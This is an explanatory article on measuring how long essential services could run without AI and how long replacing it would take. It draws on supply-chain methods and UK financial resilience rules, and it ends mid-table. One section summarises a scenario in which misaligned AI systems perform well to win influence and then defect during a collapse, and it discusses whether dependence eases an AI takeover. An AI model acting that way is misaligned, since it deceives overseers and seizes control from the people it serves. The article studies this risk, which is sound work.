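# Measuring how long society could operate without AI and how long replacing it would take

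## What the two times measure and why they are applied to AI

Supply-chain analysts use two measures, time to survive and time to recover, to assess how badly the loss of one part would hurt a larger system. Time to survive is how long the system can carry on without the part, and time to recover is how long it takes to restore or replace it. If recovery takes longer than the system can carry on, something stops working; otherwise, the loss is a nuisance. Analysts developed the measures for factories and their suppliers, but the same comparison applies to any service that depends on something it could lose, including artificial intelligence.

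A hospital with a diesel tank illustrates the comparison (all figures are invented). When a storm brings down the power line, the hospital switches to emergency generators. Its tank holds 12,000 litres and the generators burn 250 litres an hour at full load, so the hospital can run for 48 hours. If the grid company needs 30 hours to rebuild the line, the hospital has 18 hours to spare. But if the storm has also washed out the track to the broken pylon and the repair takes 72 hours, the generators stop 24 hours before the power returns, and the repair comes too late to protect the patients.

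In that story 48 hours is the time to survive, 30 or 72 hours is the time to recover, and the difference between them is the margin. More exactly, time to survive is how long a service stays at or above its minimum level after it loses a component, counting from the moment of loss. Time to recover is how long it takes, counting from the same moment, until someone has restored or replaced the component well enough for the service to hold that minimum level. Then

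margin = time to survive − time to recover

and a negative margin means that the service fails before the replacement is ready.

How long the hospital can last depends a good deal on the minimum level of service chosen. If it postpones planned operations and heats only the wards, the generators might burn 150 litres an hour, and the same tank would last 80 hours. SCDigest, a trade publication on supply chains, points out that recovery need not happen at the damaged site. If another plant can make up the missing volume within a few weeks by adding a second shift, those weeks are the time to recover. Likewise, a rented generator counts as recovery for the hospital even if the line has not been repaired.

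| Case | Time to survive | Time to recover | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick repair, full load | 48 hours | 30 hours | +18 hours |
| Slow repair, full load | 48 hours | 72 hours | −24 hours |
| Slow repair, reduced load | 80 hours | 72 hours | +8 hours |
| Slow repair, full load, rented generator after 20 hours | 48 hours | 20 hours | +28 hours |

The method deliberately leaves out the probability of a storm, so the table doesn't include it. The two measures, time to survive and time to recover, come from work that David Simchi-Levi, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues did with the car maker Ford. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) explains that managers can seldom say how likely a rare disaster is, so the analysis starts with the damage and leaves the likelihood for later.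 The paper adds that the damage often depends on how long a disruption lasts, not on what caused it. It defines time to survive as ending at the first loss of performance, and time to recover as ending only at full functionality. Those definitions are stricter than the hospital needs, because a hospital can run badly for days and still do its essential work. The definitions should therefore include a minimum level.

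### From a fuel tank to an AI system

An AI system has no stored reserve to draw on if it stops working. How long a service can keep going without the AI depends mostly on people who can still do the work, and also on how much work can pile up undone before someone is harmed.

In another example with invented numbers, the same hospital's radiology department receives 400 scans a day, and an AI system drafts the reports. Without the AI, the radiologists can read 250 scans a day, so 150 pile up daily. The hospital judges that it can have 600 unread scans before the delays start to injure patients. Its time to survive is therefore 600 divided by 150, or four days. Buying, installing and testing another company's system would take 21 days, so the margin is minus 17 days.

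Suppose next that the department does not replace radiologists who retire, because the AI works well, and that those who remain can read only 100 scans a day unaided. If the AI stops, the pile now grows by 300 scans a day, and the time to survive falls to two days. Nothing has broken and patients have noticed no change, so a record of outages would not show that the hospital has become less able to do without the AI.

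Both times start at the moment of loss, which can go unnoticed with AI because a faulty prediction may be less obvious than a power cut. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the health-software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis. The tool's training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that does not yet exist when a doctor needs the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor write that errors of this kind are hard to catch in complex models. If a hospital takes a week to discover that such a tool has stopped giving useful answers, that week counts towards the time to recover.

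Leaving the probability out suits AI because people who agree on little else agree that estimates of the probabilities are poor. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk lack a meaningful foundation, according to a summary of their essay, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Someone who accepts that argument can still calculate a margin. The radiology department has four days whether it loses its AI to a technical fault, a supplier's bankruptcy or a court order.

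The cause of the outage matters in one case, when the hospital has switched the AI off because the AI itself is dangerous. The hospital can then recover only by using another system or more people, because turning the AI back on would bring back the danger. A car maker rarely has to worry that a missing part would do damage once it was available again.

### Christiano's point of no recovery

The reason to ask the same question about a whole society comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. A misaligned AI pursues something else. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a scenario in which misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without any sudden leap in ability, in an economy that already uses AI nearly everywhere.

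The story starts with training, which keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that seeks influence also has a reason to score well, because people give more work and authority to systems that perform. Good scores therefore don't distinguish it from a system that just does its job. For a long time, such a system gains the most influence by being useful. Some systems occasionally fail badly, and people respond to the failures they can see. But Christiano notes that a society that handles small failures well may never have a medium-sized one to warn it, and it keeps handing over work.

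Eventually society reaches a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together for connected reasons. Before that point, a system that misbehaved would lose its position once people repaired the damage. When nobody can repair it any longer, a system may do better by taking what it can in the collapse than by continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects this failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock causes a few systems to fail, which pushes others further from the conditions their developers trained them for, and those fail too.

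Christiano's post gives no durations, so describing it in terms of the two times is an interpretation. People cannot live for long without services such as electricity, water, food distribution, payments and medical care. If all the AI these services rely on failed at once, each service would have a time to survive and a time to recover. Society has reached something like Christiano's point when the margin is negative across these essential services.

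The margin between the two times helps explain Christiano's remark about wars and disasters. A service might have a margin of five days in a quiet year. In a war, its spare staff are already busy, its stocks are low and its engineers cannot travel, so the time to survive shrinks while the time to recover grows. A small positive margin then becomes negative, and recovery fails for the first time. A margin calculated for calm conditions therefore overstates how well the service would cope in a crisis.

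Negative margins in many services at once look more like a necessary condition for Christiano's point than a full description of it, though. A negative margin means that a service fails for a while, but the service may still recover, as it did at the hospital that lost power for a day. For a society to be unable to recover at all, the failures have to prolong one another. Technicians cannot restart a data centre without electricity, and the electricity company may struggle to send out crews when phones and payments are down. In the worst case, the services never recover. In the post, the influence-seeking systems also remain after the collapse, and people can probably not get rid of them. No supply-chain model includes this.

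*What failure looks like* presents a scenario, not a forecast. Christiano writes, "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." His claim about dependence does not require the scenario to be right in detail. He finds it hard to see how unaided people could withstand such a failure unless society had made a large and possibly very expensive effort to rely less on brittle machines. That effort would lengthen society's time to survive.

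### Whether people would adapt in time

People disagree about whether this kind of dependence is dangerous. Some think a misaligned AI would gain little extra power from people's reliance on it, because people adapt when a technology fails by going back to older methods, improvising, or buying from someone else. Others think dependence makes a takeover easier. If people cannot switch an AI off without unacceptable harm to themselves, it does not need to defeat them by force and can take over with fewer abilities than it would otherwise need.

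Narayanan and Kapoor hold the published position closest to the first view, although they argue about AI policy in general and don't directly address how a misaligned AI could use society's dependence on it. They want governments to invest in resilience, which they define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", instead of restricting the technology in advance. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan expects the transformative effects of AI to unfold over decades and summarizes the advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." These two goals conflict a little, because wider use of AI tends to shorten the time to survive, as it did in the radiology department, unless somebody pays to maintain the older skills. A margin could show whether resilience is keeping up with diffusion.

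Nobody in this dispute denies that people adapt, but adapting takes time, and it only helps a service if it is finished before the service fails. A clinic can go back to a paper appointment book in an afternoon, but training a radiologist takes far longer. The optimists could therefore be right about the clinic's appointments and wrong about its scans during the same outage.

The early COVID-19 pandemic offers a partial test of the two times outside AI. In February 2020 Simchi-Levi and a colleague used them to estimate when typical companies would run out of parts, and predicted that the worst disruption would reach factories in the United States and Europe in mid-March. According to Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026), press reports in the week of 16 March documented widespread slowdowns and shutdowns. This match does not cleanly confirm the calculation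 about parts, because Simchi-Levi now works at Purdue and some factories closed that week to protect their workers from the virus. Still, the episode shows the difference between being able to adapt and being able to keep operating in the meantime. Even a manufacturer that is good at adapting will stop for a month if it has six weeks of stock and must wait ten weeks for parts.

### What exists and what is missing

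The two times are an established tool in logistics. *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain*, an account by Simchi-Levi that The Conference Board republished in 2015, explains that a supplier's site exposes a firm to no risk if the time to survive its loss is longer than the time to recover it. It also warns that suppliers tended to understate their recovery times because they knew the manufacturer would not accept a long one. A company that sells AI to hospitals or banks has the same motive to understate when a customer asks how soon it could restore a lost service.

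There is interest in measuring society's dependence on AI, but little has been measured so far. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human labour those systems now rely on. They call for metrics that would show this process and its tipping points, but give no survival or recovery times. Searches have so far found no published estimate of both times for any sector that depends on AI, though a bank or a hospital group could hold unpublished figures. For now, an estimate for such a sector has to combine measured outages, figures that other fields have collected for other purposes, and assumptions, and it should identify the source of each number.

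## How supply-chain analysts calculate the two times

When Simchi-Levi and colleagues worked with Ford, the company had 1,400 direct suppliers at 4,400 sites, and up to ten tiers of suppliers between it and its raw materials. Ford's managers estimated that a conventional risk analysis of the direct suppliers alone would take two or three years and be out of date when finished. They also knew that disruptions among more distant suppliers could stop production. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a supplier to Ford's own suppliers, and Ford had to idle worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. The researchers therefore built a computer model that could test every site in turn, fast enough for Ford to rerun it whenever inventory changed.

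### Removing one site at a time

The analysts first draw the supply chain as a network. Each node is a part or a manufacturing step at a particular site, and each arrow is a flow of material from one node to the next. For each node, they enter the stock, the capacity and the time it would need to recover. They also enter the profit on each vehicle.

The model then simulates the loss of one node for its full time to recover and calculates the firm's best response. The firm can use up stock, move production to another plant, buy from another supplier, or idle a factory so that scarce parts go to more profitable uses. The node's performance impact is whatever the firm still loses in vehicles, sales or profit. The analysts then restore the node and repeat the calculation for each of the others.

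Analysts compare nodes using the risk-exposure index, a number between 0 and 1 that they calculate by dividing each node's performance impact by the largest one in the analysis. If losing one plant would cost a firm $18,000 and losing its most costly node would cost $72,000, the plant has an index of 0.25. The index only ranks one firm's nodes against one another. The most costly node gets a 1 even if its loss would be trivial, and once the firm has protected that node, the plant's index rises even though losing the plant would still cost $18,000.

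### The linear program

The "best the firm could do" comes from a linear program, a calculation that finds the smallest or largest value of a sum under limits that are also sums. The simplest version in the Ford paper has a single tier, in which plants make finished products:

minimize Σⱼ fⱼ lⱼ

subject to:

Σᵢ yᵢⱼ + lⱼ ≥ dⱼ t − sⱼ, for every product j

Σⱼ yᵢⱼ ≤ cᵢ t, for every plant i that still works

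yᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and lⱼ ≥ 0

The sign Σ means "add up". The sum is over products when j is written below the sign and over plants when i is. The right-hand column of the table applies the symbols to an invented firm that sells one kind of part and has just lost the larger of its two plants.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| t | Length of the disruption, set to the time to recover | 25 days |
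| dⱼ | Demand for product j per day | 100 parts |
| sⱼ | Finished stock of product j | 600 parts |
| cᵢ | Capacity of plant i per day | 40 parts, at the second plant |
| fⱼ | Harm from one lost unit of product j, such as the lost profit | $20 |
| yᵢⱼ | Amount of product j that plant i makes during the disruption | 1,000 parts (result) |
| lⱼ | Demand for product j that the firm fails to meet | 900 parts (result) |

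The first line of the program is the total loss, which the firm wants to minimize. The first limit requires production and lost sales to account for all demand not met from stock. Without it, the total loss could be zero even when demand went unmet. The second limit keeps each working plant's production within its capacity.

Over 25 days, the hypothetical firm's customers want 2,500 parts. The firm has 600 in stock and can make 1,000 at the second plant, so it loses sales of 900 parts and $18,000 in profit.

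To find the time to survive, the analysts turn the question round. They forbid any lost demand, treat t as unknown, and look for the largest t that the limits allow:

maximize t

subject to:

Σᵢ yᵢⱼ ≥ dⱼ t − sⱼ, for every product j

Σⱼ yᵢⱼ ≤ cᵢ t, for every plant i that still works

yᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0

For the invented firm, 40t must therefore be at least 100t − 600, so t can be at most 10 days. With one product, t can be calculated more simply. The stock shrinks by 100 − 40 = 60 parts a day, so it lasts 600 / 60 = 10 days. The margin is 10 − 25 = −15 days. The firm falls 60 parts short on each of those 15 days, which again totals 900.

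The margin does not measure how bad the failure will be. Suppose the firm had only 100 parts in stock but a second plant that made 90 a day. It would still survive for 10 days and have a margin of −15 days, but it would lose 150 parts instead of 900. Analysts should therefore report the daily shortfall with the margin.

When a service's minimum level is below full demand, that level replaces dⱼ. If the customers could manage on 80 parts a day, the firm would last 600 / (80 − 40) = 15 days.

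Simchi-Levi and colleagues extend the program to many tiers for a car, which needs thousands of parts. The main addition is a bill of materials, the list of what goes into each product, which limits every node to what its scarcest input allows. An engine plant with 500 engine blocks and 1,200 pistons can build only 300 four-cylinder engines. The program also prevents a node from sending on more than it makes and has in stock, and sets the removed node's output to zero. The single-tier program can also handle a failure further up the chain if the analysts switch off every plant that depends on the lost supplier, but this overstates the loss when the firm could have redirected the remaining material.

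### Why Ford needed the time to survive

The first version of the method did not include time to survive. It relied on recovery times, which the analysts took from past experience and from surveys of Ford's buyers and suppliers. Many of those figures were inaccurate or missing, and suppliers tended to understate their recovery times. If a supplier promises to recover in two weeks but needs ten, the model removes the site for only two weeks and calculates little damage, so the site no longer appears to be a risk.

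Checking every supplier's figure would have been slow. In the account that The Conference Board republished, Simchi-Levi describes using the time to survive to find out which figures need checking. For some suppliers, he writes, even an error of 30 per cent in either direction makes very little difference. If the invented firm's recovery time of 25 days could be wrong by 30 per cent, recovery might take from 17.5 to 32.5 days, and the firm could lose from 450 to 1,350 parts. If the firm instead had 6,000 parts in stock, it would survive for 100 days and lose no parts even if recovery took 32.5 days.

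Ford could therefore calculate the time to survive for every site first. It then questioned suppliers closely only where that time was short, for example shorter than the stated recovery time plus a safety allowance. Simchi-Levi, quoted in the trade publication Supply Chain Dive, calls the time to survive "relatively objective" because a company can calculate it from its own planned flows and stocks. He recommends that many organizations start with this measure. The time to recover depends more on judgement and on what suppliers choose to disclose.

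This is good advice, but a long time to survive protects a company only if the actual recovery takes less time. According to *Study*, an MIT news article (Brehm, 2013), a European plant that made a polymer for fuel tanks, brake parts and seat fabrics took six months to restart after an accident or breakdown in 2012. A carmaker with three months of that polymer and a supplier's promise of eight weeks would have looked safe. The time to survive is also not purely objective, because it includes what other suppliers could deliver. Ford knew much less about the lower tiers, because suppliers in the car industry have long been reluctant to say who supplies them.

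### What the model found at Ford

The main published run covers the critical suppliers and Ford plants that supply the company's North American assembly plants. It measures the loss as the number of vehicles Ford would fail to build.

| Performance impact | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,773 | 61% |
| Very low | 805 | 18% |
| Low | 142 | 3% |
| Medium | 252 | 6% |
| High | 154 | 3% |
| Very high | 408 | 9% |
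| Total | 4,534 | 100% |

So Ford could lose any one of about three-fifths of the sites for that site's full recovery time without building fewer vehicles. This result depended on stock levels at the time of the analysis, so Ford kept updating the system with new inventory figures and had its staff investigate when a site's impact rose too high. Many suppliers had survival times of less than a week, while others had more than 50 weeks. Simchi-Levi regards a very long survival time as a sign of waste, and suggests that Ford could halve the stock behind such sites with little effect on its ability to respond.

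Simchi-Levi and colleagues found no correlation between what Ford spent at a site and the profit it would lose without that site. This makes sense because a car missing a sensor is as unfinished as a car missing its seats. Ford's buyers already watched the seats, but they had given little attention to one cheap sensor that put many vehicles at risk. Cheap parts are also harder to protect. Ford was too small a customer to demand a second factory from their makers, and a few makers often dominated the market.

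A two-week stoppage at one of the sites that Ford newly classed as high-impact would cost the company between several hundred thousand dollars and $2.5 billion in revenue, depending on the site. Ford also found that it had been monitoring more than 400 sites whose loss would hardly matter.

The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, partly because the researchers masked Ford's data before publishing. Elsewhere in the paper they count 2,600 direct-supplier sites with some impact on production, but the run above implies 1,761, and they do not explain the difference. An earlier run that Brehm reported also found that a short stoppage at 61 per cent of direct suppliers would not reduce profit, but it put only about 2 per cent in the most damaging group, not 9. The two runs used different measures of loss and perhaps different thresholds, so "very high" has no fixed meaning. In both runs, most sites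 are harmless and a few cheap ones are dangerous.

### How far the assumptions hold

In the model, the firm responds perfectly, which is optimistic. Suppose half of the invented firm's parts go into trucks that earn $400 each and half into cars that earn $100 each, with one part per vehicle. If the firm knows from the start that the outage will last 25 days, it can serve everyone for seven days and then build only trucks. It loses 900 cars, or $90,000. Without knowing this, the firm would probably serve everyone until the stock ran out on day 10. After that, the second plant's 40 parts a day would not cover demand for 50 trucks a day, and by day 25 the firm would have lost 150 trucks and 750 cars, or $135,000.

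If the outage ends after 10 days, the cautious plan does worse, because the firm that stopped building cars on day 7 has lost $15,000 and the firm that carried on as usual has lost nothing. Simchi-Levi and colleagues offer a procedure for firms that don't know the recovery time when a disruption begins. Managers rank the possible recovery times by importance. The procedure finds the plans that do best for the most important time, then keeps the ones that also do best for the next, and so on down the list. No other plan can beat the final one at one recovery time without doing worse at another. If managers ranked 25 days first and 10 days second, the procedure would favour stopping car production on day 7, because every plan that is best for 25 days loses at least 150 cars in the first 10.

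The models also assume that the firm can switch at once. The Ford model treats processing times as negligible, and the many-tier version treats the cost of rerouting materials and changing over a factory as negligible. Simchi-Levi and colleagues argue that these are small compared with the effects of a large disruption. That may be right about costs, but a delay can matter a lot when the time to survive is short. If the invented firm's second plant needs five days before it can make the part, survival drops from 10 days to 6⅔, and the loss over 25 days rises from 900 parts to 1,100. Hundreds of Ford's sites have a time to survive of less than a week, so the omission affects the sites where the answer matters most. In *A Multi-objective Mixed-integer Programming Approach for Supply Chain Disruption Response* (2023), Estrada-Garcia, Bi and colleagues observe that studies of disruption often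 ignore lead times and lateness, and they build a model that penalizes late deliveries along with shortages and transport costs.

The Ford analysis also removed one node at a time, though the program can remove several. Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that when a supplier is lost, other firms may turn to the same backup. If a competitor takes half of the second plant's output, the invented firm survives for 7½ days. If both plants depend on the same power line and it fails, the firm has only its stock and survives for six days.

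The later paper *Disruption risk mitigation in supply chains* (Gao, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2019) treats such joint failures in more depth, using an example with eight components, four products and four markets. One plan places stock so that the firm loses no sales when any single vendor fails. Another spends the same budget but puts more of the stock into components with more varied uses. When two particular vendors fail together, the second plan loses fewer sales, although the authors expect the first to do better in other scenarios. Their method can also use several possible recovery times for a vendor, each with its own probability. But it requires estimates of how likely each vendor is to fail and how often vendors fail together. The Ford method lets managers postpone those estimates.

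These simplifications all make a firm look safer than it is, since they lengthen the time to survive or shrink the loss. But the model includes only the stocks and alternative suppliers that someone has entered, so it also makes a firm look less safe by leaving out improvisation, such as shipping a car without a minor feature and fitting it later. The Ford paper does not compare a calculated loss with the loss in an actual disruption, so readers cannot tell from it which error is larger.

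The claim that a disruption's length matters more than its cause holds up reasonably well once analysts know the length. A factory closed for 25 days delivers nothing in that time, whether the cause is a strike or a broken machine. But the cause helps determine the length. Simchi-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that recovering from damaged tooling may take a different amount of time than recovering from a process failure. The cause can also change the time to survive. If the invented firm keeps its 600 parts at the plant that burns down, it falls short on the first day, because the second plant cannot meet demand alone. An earthquake might close both plants. Analysts can account for this by describing each kind of loss separately and stating which stocks and backups would remain, though that is harder when the lost component is an adversary that works against its own replacement.

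### A version for retail

Ford's model leaves out the sudden loss of customers, which shops and warehouses can face as well as the sudden loss of suppliers. *Identifying Risk Exposure in a Global Retail Supply Chain* (Xu, 2021), an MIT thesis written after the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, adapts the two times to a retailer. It ranks the nodes in the supply chain by a measure called risk exposure time, so the firm knows which to examine first.

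Xu also tries using the weighted average lead time from the disrupted node to a distribution centre as the time to recover. A retailer can probably get this figure from its own shipping records instead of relying on a supplier's promise. But normal shipping times are a poor guide to how long it takes to rebuild a factory, so this measure suits a blocked route better than a destroyed site.

Xu defines the time to survive in two ways. When supply fails, it is the time until performance suffers, much as at Ford. When demand fails, it is the time until the firm runs out of storage space. For example, a warehouse with room for 3,000 more crates can carry on for six days if 500 more arrive each day than leave. The limit in this case is reached when space fills up, as with the radiology department's unread scans, rather than when stock runs out.

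## Choosing the service, the AI component and the kind of loss to measure

Two careful people asked how long a country's banks could run without AI can answer "six hours" and "six months" unless they first agree on the service, its minimum level, the AI component and the kind of loss. Some banking services could stop for a month, but others could not stop for an afternoon, and "AI" might mean one company's fraud detector or every large language model in use. Ford's analysts had a more specific question, because they knew that they wanted to protect vehicle assembly and that they might lose one of several thousand listed sites.

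### Services instead of industries

British financial regulators have already turned these choices into rules for firms, so their documents are a useful precedent. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets. Both start with the business service, which the PRA defines as something that delivers a specific outcome to an identifiable user outside the firm. "Mortgages" does not meet this definition because it is a collection of services. The FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021) counts viewing a mortgage account online and telephone mortgage banking as two separate services.

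Dividing an industry up like this matters because its services fail at different speeds. Suppose a bank uses AI to check the wage payments that employers send it, and nearly all of them pay on the 28th. If the bank loses the AI on the 1st, almost nobody misses a wage for 27 days, but if it loses the AI on the 27th, it has only one day. The same bank could perhaps go weeks without approving new mortgages, so an average across the two services would be inaccurate for both.

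After choosing a service, the analyst has to identify the internal steps it depends on. The PRA gives the example of a firm that executes trades for clients. If the risk-management department must clear each trade first, that clearance is part of the service, even though clients never see it. AI is often used in internal steps like this. A hospital's scan-reading service, for example, includes sorting urgent scans from routine ones, so an AI that only does the sorting can still delay the reports if it fails.

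### How much disruption counts as failure

The Ford model counted any lost vehicle as a failure. A society tolerates a good deal of reduced service, so an estimate using the same rule would wrongly count minor disruptions, such as longer queues, as failures.

The regulators use an impact tolerance, which is the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service. Firms must express it as a length of time and may add other measures. To find it, the PRA suggests, a firm can assume that the service is unavailable for some period, judge the harm, and try a longer period if the harm is bearable. If the firm decides that five days without the service would put the country's financial stability at risk, it sets the tolerance at less than five days. It has to ignore the cause and probability of the disruption, as Simchi-Levi and colleagues did at Ford. The tolerance has to hold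 on ordinary days and at peak times, which for the wage payments means the 27th.

The two regulators focus on different harms. The PRA asks when a disruption would threaten the firm, an insurer's policyholders or, for larger firms, financial stability. The FCA asks when it would cause "intolerable harm" to customers or put markets at risk. Intolerable harm is much worse than inconvenience, and customers cannot easily recover from it. In the FCA's invented examples, a firm running electronic wallets that some people depend on to pay their bills sets its tolerance at two hours, while a firm handling motor insurance claims allows two days.

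A tolerance can also cover a service that is running badly. A firm might decide that it can operate below a certain percentage of its normal capacity for only a set time. The radiology department's limit of 600 unread scans works similarly, since it lets the department fall behind for a while.

An impact tolerance is close to a time to survive, but the two differ when there is a fallback. Suppose the electronic wallet firm, whose tolerance is two hours, screens payments for fraud with AI. If payments stop as soon as the AI does, the firm can survive for two hours. If it can screen payments with fixed rules for six hours before fraud forces it to stop them, it can survive for eight. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios, which amounts to a rule against negative margins. The PRA also wants firms to test some scenarios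 in which they expect to fail, so that boards know where the limits are.

The scheme has two weaknesses as a model for measuring society's dependence on AI. Firms set their own tolerances, and the FCA declined to give a precise definition of intolerable harm because it varies between firms and sectors. A firm that chooses a longer tolerance has less work to do, and only its board and supervisors can stop it from choosing one.

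A tolerance for one firm also assumes that the rest of the system is working. Customers of a failed wallet company can often pay some other way, but not if every company has failed. The FCA accepts that harm builds up faster when, for example, telephone banking, online banking and access to cash fail together. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) describes a tolerance for the whole system, under which critical payments must be completed by the end of the day they are due. It was then the only tolerance the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had set. Estimating a sector's time to survive requires a limit of this kind, which can't be found by adding up the limits of individual firms.

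### The component and four ways of losing it

An AI product rests on a model, which may belong to another company, and the model runs in data centres that may belong to a third. The analyst has to say which of these layers fails. A hospital with two radiology products has a backup if one vendor goes bankrupt, but not if both products use the same model and that model fails. *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* (Leach, 2026) warns that suppliers that look diversified on paper may still depend on one model, one cloud or one layer of software that coordinates the rest.

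Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of answers from 196 British financial firms, reports that third parties supply 53 per cent of the AI systems that matter most to those firms. The three largest suppliers of models account for 54 per cent of the reported supply relationships, and the three largest cloud and computing companies for 79 per cent. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

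The kind of loss matters as much as the layer. The table again uses the invented radiology department, which receives 400 scans a day, can read 250 a day without AI, and can have a backlog of 600 before patients come to harm. Buying, installing and testing another company's system takes 21 days.

| Loss scenario | What happens (invented) | The pile grows by | Time to survive | Time to recover | Margin |
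|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider down | The provider goes bankrupt overnight. A neighbouring hospital, whose AI still works, takes 50 scans a day. | 100 a day | 6 days | 21 days | −15 days |
| All leading models down | The neighbour can no longer help, and there is no other system to buy. Recruiting enough radiologists takes 90 days. | 150 a day | 4 days | 90 days | −86 days |
| Planned withdrawal | The provider gives 14 days' notice. The hospital orders another system at once and hires temporary staff who read 70 scans a day. | 80 a day | 7½ days | 7 days | +½ day |
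| Models run but cannot be trusted | A fault spoils half of the reports. The hospital notices after 10 days and then replaces the system. | 200 a day | 3 days | 31 days | −28 days |

"One provider down" can still mean very different events. If the provider has a technical fault and returns after two days, the margin is plus four days. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank has cited outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for financial firms not to rely on a single provider of critical software. An estimate therefore needs to state why the provider is down, or at least whether it will come back.

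When all the leading models fail, the time to survive shortens because neighbouring hospitals have their own backlogs of scans, and the time to recover lengthens because every hospital is trying to recruit the same radiologists. Multiplying the one-provider result by the number of hospitals would miss both effects. Such a loss could have a single cause. UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body, notes in its summary of a Bank of England report that many firms could suffer together if attackers broke into a supplier they share, or if a service they all use closed as a precaution.

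Notice helps because the hospital can start replacing the AI before losing it. Without temporary staff, the department survives for four days, so it would need at least 17 days' notice to cover a 21-day replacement. Notice helps much less when the hospital has nothing to switch to. If all the leading models were withdrawn after the same 14 days' notice, the hospital would still need 76 more days to recruit radiologists, and its margin would be minus 68½ days.

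### When the clocks start

In the scenario with untrustworthy models, the department's screens show nothing wrong for ten days because the AI still returns a draft for every scan, on time and in the usual format. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Jonathan Shelby (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, calls this silent degradation. The paper gives the example of a lender whose AI scores loan applications. When the lender starts to attract customers unlike those in the model's training data, the model scores applications as quickly as before but less and less accurately. A provider can cause the same problem by changing the underlying model. Equipment that checks only whether a system responds will report no fault in either case.

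The regulators' rules already cover this case, although they do not mention AI. The PRA considers a service to be outside its impact tolerance if the firm continues to provide it but with insufficient integrity. The minimum service level should therefore include correctness as well as output. The table does this by counting a wrong report as an unread scan, since someone has to read the scan again. This is lenient, because staff know that an unread scan is waiting but may not know that a report is wrong.

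Both clocks then start when the AI's work first falls below the stated standard, and the time to recover includes the delay before detection:

margin = time to survive − (time to detect + time to restore or replace after detection)

For the department, that is 3 − (10 + 21) = −28 days. The service had been below its minimum level for a week before anyone looked for a replacement. Counting from the day of detection gives the same result, because the time left to survive is then −7 days and the replacement takes 21. Subtracting the ten days from the time to survive and also adding them to the time to recover would wrongly count them twice.

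During a silent failure, the radiologists also don't fall back on reading 250 scans a day by themselves, because they think the AI is working. If they noticed the fault after one day, they would have 200 wrong reports and could then let another 400 scans pile up at 150 a day. The department would survive for about 3⅔ days and recover after 22, so the margin would be about minus 18 days instead of minus 28. Somebody would still have to reread the first day's 400 scans to find the 200 wrong reports. After ten days there would be 4,000 scans to reread, and the 31 days in the table do not include that work.

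Whether a faulty AI is worse than no AI depends on how much it gets wrong. Switching the department's AI off leaves 150 scans a day unread. Judged only by the number of scans affected, a fault does more damage than that if it spoils more than 150 of the 400 reports, and less if it spoils 20. The regulators likewise allow for either option. The PRA accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot vouch for its data. The FCA lets a firm resume a degraded service if it has checked that doing so is safe and more beneficial than staying closed.

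A hurried recovery can also do damage. In 2022 the Bank of England ran an exercise that simulated corruption of the data behind retail payments. Afterwards the Financial Policy Committee kept its end-of-day limit, but recognized that trying to meet it in such a case might harm financial stability more than missing it.

A model that gets worse gradually has no obvious moment of loss, so somebody has to choose one in advance. Shelby recommends setting a threshold of correctness below which a firm treats the model as failed, and testing the model regularly on cases with known answers. The time between tests gives a rough estimate of how long a fault will go unnoticed. If the radiology department tests weekly, and a sudden fault is equally likely to begin at any point in the week, a fault large enough for the test to show will be noticed after 3½ days on average. Smaller faults will take longer.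 Shelby concedes that this monitoring is much harder when a firm reaches the model through another company's interface, because the firm cannot inspect the model and the version may change without notice.

Leach, the chief strategy officer of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, adds two delays that an estimate can easily miss. Several heads of security told him that when they tested the emergency stop for their AI services, some services did not stop at once and staff had to isolate them step by step. He also argues that a system has recovered only when someone has validated its behaviour, not when it comes back online. He therefore wants managers to report the time to detect a change in behaviour, the time to contain an AI that acts by itself, and the time to restore validated output. He gives no measured values for these times, and he wrote the article with contributions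 from Rubrik, a data-security company with a commercial interest in recovery, but his definitions fit the two clocks well.

The delays matter more when the system around the AI has little slack, meaning spare time or capacity. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that people struggle even to understand errors in complex, tightly coupled systems, which leave little slack for detecting them. The radiology department has four days of slack in a visible outage, while a payment service whose AI approves transactions within seconds may have almost none.

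### Shelby's register and matrix

Silent degradation is part of Shelby's proposed AI Resilience Framework, which applies the British rules to AI. The framework is the closest thing found so far to a procedure for making the choices in this section. A firm starts by drawing up a register of every AI component behind each important service, including AI hidden inside purchased software or added by a team without telling anyone. It then judges each component's criticality (how much the service depends on it) and substitutability (how easily the service could continue without it). In later steps, the firm extends its impact tolerances to cover correctness, tests its fallbacks, and looks for providers that support several services.

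Substitutability has three classes. The right-hand column below translates them into the two times, which Shelby does not use.

| Class | Shelby's definition | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
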